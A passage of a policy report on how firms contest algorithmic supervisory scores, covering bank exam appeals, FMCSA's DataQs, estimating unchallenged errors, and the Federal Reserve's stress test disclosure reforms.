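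The shared-loan row stands out because banks won about a fifth of those cases. A panel of senior credit examiners from several agencies hears them, and its members must be independent of the team that rated the loan. That could explain the difference, but so could the subject of the cases. Whether one borrower can repay is a narrower question than whether a bank's management deserves a better rating, and a single document can settle it. The OCC could learn more by having two reviewers decide the same closed cases, with the original rating hidden from one of them.

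### Fear of retaliation

Banks may also choose not to appeal because they fear retaliation at the next examination. The OCC lists this fear among the possible reasons for the low number of appeals, along with doubts about whether the process is fair and the possibility that informal talks resolve most disputes. The American Banker article argues that fear is the main cause. Neither source measures how often retaliation happens, and the low number of appeals is consistent with all of these explanations.

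Some people don't appeal because they don't know how to or expect no answer. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users whose posts had been removed. Of these, 245 had not appealed, and some gave those reasons. A bank has lawyers who can work out how to appeal, but it may also expect no answer.

The OCC already checks for retaliation. Its ombudsman contacts the bank after a decision, again 60 days later, and once more after the next examination. If he confirms a complaint, he can recommend excluding the examiners involved from the bank's next examination. But a bank that is afraid of its supervisor has to complain to an official who works for the same agency, so an absence of complaints is little evidence that examiners aren't retaliating.

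A supervisor with a scoring model could look for retaliation without asking anyone. Suppose examiners' scores for a group of banks average 0.1 above the model's estimates before the banks appeal and 0.4 above afterwards, while the gap at similar banks that didn't appeal stays at 0.1. That would be a reason to read the files but not proof of retaliation, since banks may appeal just as their problems are getting worse in ways only examiners can see. With 11 appeals a year, the supervisor would also need many years of data.

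According to the FDIC, community banks have filed the vast majority of the appeals it has received. This slightly weakens the worry that only rich firms will object, but the FDIC supervises mostly small banks, so they would file most of the appeals even if they were less likely to appeal than large banks.

### A channel for many small disputes

The US trucking regulator, FMCSA, has a system for handling thousands of objections a month, a volume that appeals panels would not cope with. The agency ranks trucking companies by safety, using roadside inspections and crash reports, to help it decide which ones to investigate. A company or driver can ask for a correction to one of these records through a website called DataQs. For example, an officer may have assigned an inspection to the wrong company or entered a violation twice, or a violation may still be on file after a court dismissed the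 ticket.

DataQs sends the request to the agency that supplied the record, usually a state police force or transport department. This is efficient because that agency has the paperwork. But the officer who recorded the violation may be the one asked whether it was correct, and a company whose request was refused has often had to ask the same agency again.

FMCSA has proposed two ways to fix this. In 2023 it proposed hearing some final appeals itself, mainly those about how to interpret the rules. In 2025 it instead proposed requiring states to improve their reviews as a condition of receiving safety grants. States would have to answer within set deadlines and offer further rounds of review, with someone other than the original decision-maker handling the later rounds. This is less independent than an appeal to another agency, but it is practical for a large number of small disputes.

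DataQs mostly handles the first of Larkfield's five grounds, wrong data, and a little of the second, a poor fit between model and case. Companies can submit certain kinds of crash, such as one where another driver hit a stopped truck from behind, and ask FMCSA to rule that the trucker couldn't have prevented it. If FMCSA agrees, it leaves the crash out of the company's crash ranking. Companies can't use DataQs to argue that the ranking formula gives crashes too much weight.

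A bank supervisor could copy the basic design to handle errors in quarterly reports, where a form and a fast answer are enough. It should also copy the practice of filing every request in one system, by type of record. If 30 companies get the same violation removed, and all 30 were inspected at one weighing station, the agency has good reason to check the station's other inspections without waiting for more complaints.

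### Errors that nobody challenged

Suppose a supervisor scores 400 firms in a year, 20 challenge their scores and eight win. The supervisor could correctly report an error rate of 2 per cent (eight in 400) only if the 380 unchallenged scores, which nobody has checked, were all correct.

The supervisor picks 50 of the 380 unchallenged scores at random and examines them as carefully as if the firms had complained. Five of the 50, or 10 per cent, are wrong. If the same share applies to all 380, about 38 are wrong, including those five. Adding the eight successful challenges gives about 46 errors in 400 scores, or 11.5 per cent.

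| | Firms | Wrong scores | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 20 | 8 (known) | 40% |
| Not challenged | 380 | About 38 (estimated) | 10% |
| All | 400 | About 46 | 11.5% |

The estimate is rough because it rests on five errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate among unchallenged firms runs from about 3 to 22 per cent, or about 13 to 83 wrong scores. The overall rate could therefore be from about 5 to 23 per cent. Even the low end is more than double the 2 per cent that the supervisor would have reported. If the supervisor checked 200 firms and found 20 errors, the range would narrow to about 24 to 57 wrong scores.

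Applying the challengers' 40 per cent error rate to every firm, which would give 160 errors, would be just as wrong. Firms challenge when they have a reason to, so challengers' scores should be wrong more often than other firms' scores.

For the check, someone has to ask each of the 50 firms the questions that a challenge would have answered, such as whether it bought or sold a large portfolio that year. Rerunning the model for those firms would reveal only typing mistakes.

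Random checks measure how common the problem is but are a slow way to find every affected firm. At two days per firm, examining the remaining 330 would take 660 working days. A successful challenge narrows the search because it reveals a cause. If Larkfield wins because the model treats purchased loans as new lending, the supervisor can list every bank that bought a portfolio that year, recalculate those scores without the purchased loans, and look closely at the banks whose results change. There may be 25 such banks, nine of them with changed results, and the work would take a few weeks.

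When a firm wins a challenge, the supervisor should use the reason it won to decide where to look for related errors. If someone mistyped one bank's data, the supervisor should check that person's other work. If the cause was a programming error, the supervisor should rerun the model for every firm. If a committee misused a rank as evidence, the supervisor should reread that committee's other decisions rather than recheck the scores, which are not at fault. If Larkfield won only because an examiner missed a deadline, other firms' scores may need no review. The reviewer should therefore record the cause in every decision, in words that the modelling team can act on.

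Current appeals systems do only part of this. The FDIC can combine appeals that rest on similar facts, but this helps only banks that have appealed. The OCC proposes to publish decisions without the banks' names, along with an annual report on the number, topics and length of appeals. Another bank might recognise its own case in a published decision, but by then its 60 days to appeal may have passed. Lyons and colleagues argue more generally that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a fault in the algorithm, and that an audit may be better at finding it. In Robodebt, repeated rulings against the method did not end its use.

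The supervisor should therefore correct the other scores without waiting for firms to apply, and it should not enforce a deadline that they missed because of its mistake. It should tell them what was wrong and refund any fees or fines that depended on the error. It needs some limit on how far back it looks, since old scores have mostly stopped mattering and the records may be gone. For a score that lasts a year, correcting the current one and the one before it is probably enough. A fine or a published finding can still do damage after five years, so the supervisor should look further back for those.

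Some of the errors will favour the banks. Banks don't challenge scores that are too lenient, so all eight successful challenges made a score more lenient. In the random check, perhaps two of the five wrong scores are too low because the model overlooked, say, a large loan to a failing company. About 15 of the 380 unchallenged banks may then be riskier than the supervisor thinks. The supervisor should correct these scores too, but it must first give each bank the reasons and a chance to reply, because the correction is a new adverse decision.

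## The Federal Reserve's stress test, from internal validation to public challenge

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test helps set capital requirements for large American banks, so a dispute over a bank's result can involve billions of dollars. For years, a bank could ask the Federal Reserve to reconsider its result but could not see the full equations behind it. The Federal Reserve published the equations in 2025 and must now invite comments every year on material changes to its models. The test therefore helps to show what outside criticism can add to validation and what drawbacks it may have.

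### From a recession to a capital buffer

Congress required the test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal to open up the models, explains who takes part. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets do so every year, and most of those with between $100 billion and $250 billion do so every other year. The test has five steps:

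1. Staff write a scenario for a severe recession. They choose a path for unemployment first and then make output and other variables fit it.
2. The banks report their loans, securities, trading positions and income on standard forms.
3. A set of 21 component models turns the scenario and the banks' data into projected losses and revenue. Some models cover one type of asset, such as credit card loans, while others project income and expenses.
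4. The Federal Reserve combines these projections into a capital ratio for each bank in each of nine quarters. The ratio divides common equity tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by risk-weighted assets.
5. The fall from the starting ratio to the lowest projected one, plus a year of planned dividends, gives the bank's stress capital buffer.

In the 2026 scenario, which the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, unemployment rises by almost 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent. House prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to financial markets and the default of their largest trading partner.

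Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 13.0 per cent, and the models project a low point of 9.2 per cent. The bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.6 per cent of its risk-weighted assets over four quarters. Its buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is then:

13.0 − 9.2 + 0.6 = 4.4

The bank has to hold this on top of a minimum of 4.5 per cent, so it needs a ratio of at least 8.9 per cent, and more if other buffers apply. If it falls short, it faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

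Suppose the bank shows that a model overstated its losses, and the correction raises the low point to 9.8 per cent. The buffer falls to 3.8 per cent (13.0 − 9.8 + 0.6). With $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the reduction of 0.6 percentage points equals $3 billion. The bank already had this money and could lend it, but before the correction it couldn't pay it out to shareholders without using part of its buffer.

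Some errors make no difference to the buffer. The rules set a minimum buffer of 2.5 per cent, which this bank reaches once its low point is 11.1 per cent, so proving that the true low point is 11.5 per cent would not lower the buffer further. Similarly, if the ratio bottoms out in the sixth quarter, an overstated loss in the eighth changes the buffer only if it pushes the ratio to a new low. A bank therefore needs to know how its ratio moves through the nine quarters to tell which errors are worth disputing.

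### Validation inside the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve has its own team to validate its stress test models, separate from the people who develop them. In 2012 it also set up a council of outside academics to advise on validation. On paper, this is stronger validation than many suptech tools receive, and it resembles the independent review that the Federal Reserve used to describe in detail in its guidance for banks.

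In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Federal Reserve managed the risks of individual models but had not fully applied the same principles to the system of models as a whole. The combined output of those models sets the capital requirement.

The gap matters because small errors can add up. Suppose each of the 21 models can misstate a bank's lowest capital ratio by about 0.1 percentage points in either direction. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the typical total error is a little under 0.5 points (0.1 times the square root of 21). If a shared mistaken assumption about how the economy recovers pushes all the errors in the same direction, the total is 2.1 points. A validator who checked the models separately would see an error of 0.1 points in each and could reasonably pass them all.

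Validators also have few severe recessions to test the projections against. They can check how well a model explains past credit card losses, but not whether 9.2 per cent is the right low point for one bank in 2026.

Before 2025, banks could do only limited checking of their own. The Federal Reserve sent them the scenario by mid-February and published each bank's projected losses, revenue and capital ratios in June. It also described its models in general terms and, from 2019, published more information on projected loss rates for groups of loans and for hypothetical portfolios. A bank could see that its projected losses on corporate loans were unusually high for loans of that quality, but it usually couldn't trace the difference to a particular coefficient, the number that determines, for example, how much a one-point rise in unemployment increases losses.

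### Two successful requests for reconsideration

Since the Federal Reserve introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020, a bank has been able to ask the Board of Governors to reconsider the size of its buffer. The bank must make the request within 15 days of receiving notice of its buffer and explain in detail why the buffer should change. It can also ask for an informal hearing. The Board normally has 30 days to answer.

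Five banks, including Goldman Sachs, made requests in the first year, and the Board left all five buffers unchanged. Goldman made another request in 2024 and gave the Board further information about some of its past expenses. The Board agreed to treat those expenses differently in the projection, which lowered Goldman's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent. The Board also said it would consider changing its reporting forms to capture such expenses in future tests.

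In September 2025 Morgan Stanley won a larger reduction, from 5.1 to 4.3 per cent. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a cut of that size lowers required capital by $4 billion, and one the size of Goldman's lowers it by $1 billion.

Goldman's case resembles Larkfield's. The bank knew something about its expenses that the forms did not capture, and a better-validated model would still have projected those expenses from the same incomplete form. The Board's interest in changing the forms also shows how one bank's objection can help others if someone follows it up.

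The procedure has weaknesses. The Board that approved the models also decides whether their results for a bank are wrong, so the reviewer is not independent of the models. Banks also have only 15 days to work out why a system of 21 models produced a surprising result, and they must do so without the equations. By comparison, NICE had to give the companies it consulted 42 days with a working copy of a single model.

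A bank could ask the Board to reconsider only its own buffer. If it suspected that a model overstated commercial property losses for all banks, it could argue this in seeking a lower buffer, but the Board could grant the request without fixing the model.

### A lawsuit that ended without a judgment

On 24 December 2024 five associations sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio (Bank Policy Institute, *Complaint*, 2024). Two represented banks (the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute), and three represented business more widely (the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two groups from Ohio). Van Voris and Levitt's *Bank groups sue Fed over stress tests, seeking transparency* reports that the associations wanted the court to declare the models and scenarios for the 2024, 2025 and 2026 tests unlawful. They also wanted the public to be able to comment on models before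 the Federal Reserve used them.

American Banker's *Banks sue Fed over stress tests* reports that the associations supported the buffer and the use of stress tests to set it. But they objected that the Federal Reserve designed the models in secret and that the results changed from year to year without explanation. They argued that if a model in effect fixes how much capital every large bank must hold, the Federal Reserve should adopt it as it would adopt a rule, after publishing it and considering comments.

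The day before the suit, the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek comments on its models. The associations thought this might address some or all of their concerns but sued anyway to protect their legal position. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, who later became the Board's Vice Chair for Supervision, regretting that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

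In the Bank Policy Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Motion For Summary Judgment*, the associations asked for a ruling by the end of October 2025, but they never got one. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case while the Federal Reserve prepared to disclose its models, according to Central Banking's *Fed agrees to unveil stress test models in transparency U-turn*. A judge later stayed the case at the request of both sides. The associations thought their resources "would be better spent" on the new rules, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. Jon Hill (2026), in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* for the legal news service Law360, reports that they dropped the suit on 3 December 2026, after the Federal Reserve had finalised the rules.

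The suit put pressure on the Federal Reserve but set no precedent, so a bank that wants another supervisor to publish a capital model can't cite a judgment that the law requires publication. It is also unsettled whether a future Board could return to confidential models, although it would first have to repeal its own rules.

### The proposal, the frozen buffers and the final rules

The Board released its proposals in October 2025 and formally published the one on models in November. Alongside it, the Board provided documentation of the models for the 2026 test, covering their equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for choosing them. The Board proposed to publish this documentation every year and to take comments on any material change to a model before putting the change into use. It would also publish each year's scenarios for comment.

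The Federal Reserve asked about a more far-reaching alternative, writing the models into its regulations as legal text. This would have given banks very firm assurance about the formula, but the Board would have had to amend a regulation to correct an equation, and a programming error might have become law.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, a notice of extension, records that the Board moved the comment deadline from 22 January to 21 February 2026 after commenters asked for more time. With the extension, the 2026 test was due before the Board could consider the comments. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) therefore kept to the previous year's approach, with limited adjustments, and the Board voted in February to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027.

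Bowman defended the delay as a chance to correct any deficiencies in the models first. Governor Michael Barr voted against it. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, Barr (2026) wanted to calculate new buffers from the 2026 test because the old ones did not reflect the banks' current risks. He had opposed taking comments on the models because he thought it would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the delay as the first example.

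The Board issued the final rules on 30 September 2026 by a vote of six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Brazilian news site TNOnline summarises them in *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. The rules largely follow the proposals. One rule requires the Board to seek comments each year on the scenarios and on material model changes, and it sets the models for the 2027 test. Under the same rule, the Board tests banks with large trading operations against two market shocks and counts the larger loss.

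The other rule bases a bank's buffer on the average of its last two annual tests, if the bank took part in both. The Board will start averaging in 2028, so that the calculation uses only models the public has commented on. It expects the reforms together to reduce year-to-year changes in capital requirements by about half, without materially changing total requirements.

Averaging two years' results would by itself halve the typical annual change in a bank's requirement over many years, if results varied independently from year to year. Suppose a bank's calculated buffers in three successive tests are 4.4, 3.2 and 4.0 per cent. Without averaging, the requirement falls by 1.2 percentage points and then rises by 0.8. With averaging, it is 3.8 per cent after the second test and 3.6 per cent after the third, a change of only 0.2 points. The reduction for a particular bank may be larger or smaller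 than half.

Averaging also spreads out mistakes. An error that adds 0.6 percentage points to one test raises the buffer by 0.3 points for two years instead of 0.6 points for one. For the bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $1.5 billion in each of the two years. When the Board accepts a bank's objection, it should correct the stored test result as well as the current buffer, so that the error doesn't carry into the next average.

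### What the 2026 test showed

All 32 banks in the 2026 test stayed above their minimum capital requirements. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected total losses of $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. Even so, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent (Associated Press, 2026, *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual 'stress test'*).

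Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reports that this was the smallest decline since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020. Only 22 banks took the 2025 test, so the comparison with that year needs some care. The result was mild because higher projected interest income more than offset larger projected loan losses and smaller gains on securities. A dispute about the models that project income can therefore matter as much as one about the models that project losses.

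The 2026 results had no effect on capital requirements, so no bank had a new buffer to contest. The freeze may have worked against some banks, although Barr's objection might suggest that it favoured the industry. For example, a bank whose ratio fell by 1.6 points and that planned dividends of 0.6 per cent would have had a calculated buffer of 2.2 per cent, raised to 2.5 by the floor. If its frozen buffer was 4.4 per cent, the freeze required it to hold 1.9 points more. The freeze favoured banks that had become riskier since the test used to set their frozen buffer. The combined ratio doesn't show how many banks were in either group.

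### The case for disclosure and Barr's case against it

The Federal Reserve argues that banks will understand how much capital each line of business requires. A bank that wants to expand its credit card lending can estimate the effect on its buffer beforehand, instead of learning it from the June results. The Board thinks better planning could help banks lend more to households and businesses. It also hopes that outsiders will find errors in the models, as Bowman said when the Board froze the buffers.

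Some evidence suggests that comments lead to changes. The Board revised the proposed scenarios for 2026 partly in response to comments, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two new provisions of the final framework came from the public. These changes show that the Board listened, but they do not establish that its projections became more accurate.

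Barr's main concern is that banks will adapt to the models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that gaming and less conservative modelling would lead to overly optimistic projections and eventually to weaker capital requirements.

Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6 per cent of their value in a severe recession, but the model projects 6 per cent for the first and 3 per cent for the second. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets sells $50 billion of the first and buys $50 billion of the second. Its projected losses fall from $3 billion to $1.5 billion, which lowers its required buffer by 0.3 percentage points, leaving taxes aside, but its actual losses in a severe recession would still be $3 billion. If ten banks find the same weakness, they will all hold the same mispriced loans when a recession comes.

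Moving into loans with lower projected losses isn't always gaming, however. If those loans really are safer, the bank has done what a capital requirement should encourage. Disclosure does harm where the model is wrong, which is also where outside criticism would be most useful. But a bank has an incentive to report only the errors that raise its buffer.

One-sided comments could weaken the test even if every comment were correct. Suppose the models contain ten errors, each of which shifts a typical bank's projected fall in capital by 0.1 percentage points. Five make the fall too large and five make it too small, so they cancel out. If the banks report only the first five and the Board fixes them, the requirement will be 0.5 points too low, or $2.5 billion for the bank in the example.

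The Federal Reserve could address this without keeping its models secret. Anyone can comment, including academics and groups that want higher capital requirements, but few of them have a bank's resources or data. The Federal Reserve's validators would therefore have to search for the errors that nobody outside has a reason to report. They could also watch for gaming by comparing projected losses with the interest rates banks charge. If banks move into loans with low projected losses but high interest rates, lenders may see a risk that the model misses.

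Barr's argument about stagnation is harder to answer. Someone who found an error in the documentation in October 2025 could not expect a correction to affect any bank's buffer before 2027. The normal delay will probably be shorter, because opening all the models at once was a larger job than an annual revision will be. But even a short comment period is awkward if a new risk appears a few months before the test. In that case, the Board could run an extra scenario that informs examiners but doesn't change capital requirements until the public has commented.

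Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to making the test more predictable. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said of the averaging proposal, as Banking Dive reports. A bank that knows how the models treat commercial property can still be surprised by a scenario in which commercial property collapses. If it can also predict the scenario, little surprise is left. The Board could preserve some of that surprise by using banks' data from before it publishes the scenarios, so that banks can't rearrange their loans in response. They could still adapt to the models over several years.

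The Board expects total requirements to stay about the same, while Barr, who also voted against the final rules, expects the test to become significantly weaker. There is no evidence yet on either prediction, because the first buffers from the revised models are due in 2027 and banks will need time to change their portfolios.

### What each route can correct

Reconsideration and public comment now exist side by side, but they suit different objections.

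| Objection | Reconsideration of one buffer | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| A past expense will not recur | Can correct it for that bank | Can improve the forms, but not this year's buffer |
| A model can't tell purchased loans from new lending | Can adjust the result of a bank that asks | Can lead to a new data field for all banks |
| A programming error overstates mortgage losses | Can help the banks that notice it | Can correct it for every bank in a later test |
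| The scenario is too severe | Little use, since all banks face the same scenario | Can change it before the test |
| A model understates losses | No bank has a reason to ask | Anyone can raise it, but few have a reason to |

Public comment can't replace reconsideration, partly because the Federal Reserve posts comments on its website and warns people not to include confidential information. A bank can hardly attach the contract for an unannounced purchase or a breakdown of its legal costs to a comment, but it can send such evidence with a request for reconsideration.

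The two routes also work at different times. A comment can change the models for a later test, but a bank that has just received a buffer of 4.4 per cent needs a decision about that buffer. Even a long series of successful requests for lower buffers could leave a faulty model in use, as happened with the tribunal rulings in Robodebt. Comments from banks' associations can address such faults. According to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, the associations that dropped the suit still want a better model of non-interest income, for example in how it links income from card fees to the cost of card rewards.

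Disclosure should make individual requests stronger too. A bank that has the equations and coefficients can rebuild the model, remove the disputed assumption and show that the assumption accounts for, say, 0.6 percentage points of the buffer. Before 2025, a bank could say little more than that the result looked wrong. This work takes modellers and time, so the Board should consider allowing more than 15 days for objections to a model rather than to a figure on a form.

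Public comment could also become a new reason to dismiss individual objections. The Board could tell a bank that the public has already examined the model and that the bank should have objected then. But a bank can't comment in February on a poor fit that it will discover only from its results in June. Public comment is a broader kind of validation, but a model that passes it can still be wrong about one bank's expenses.
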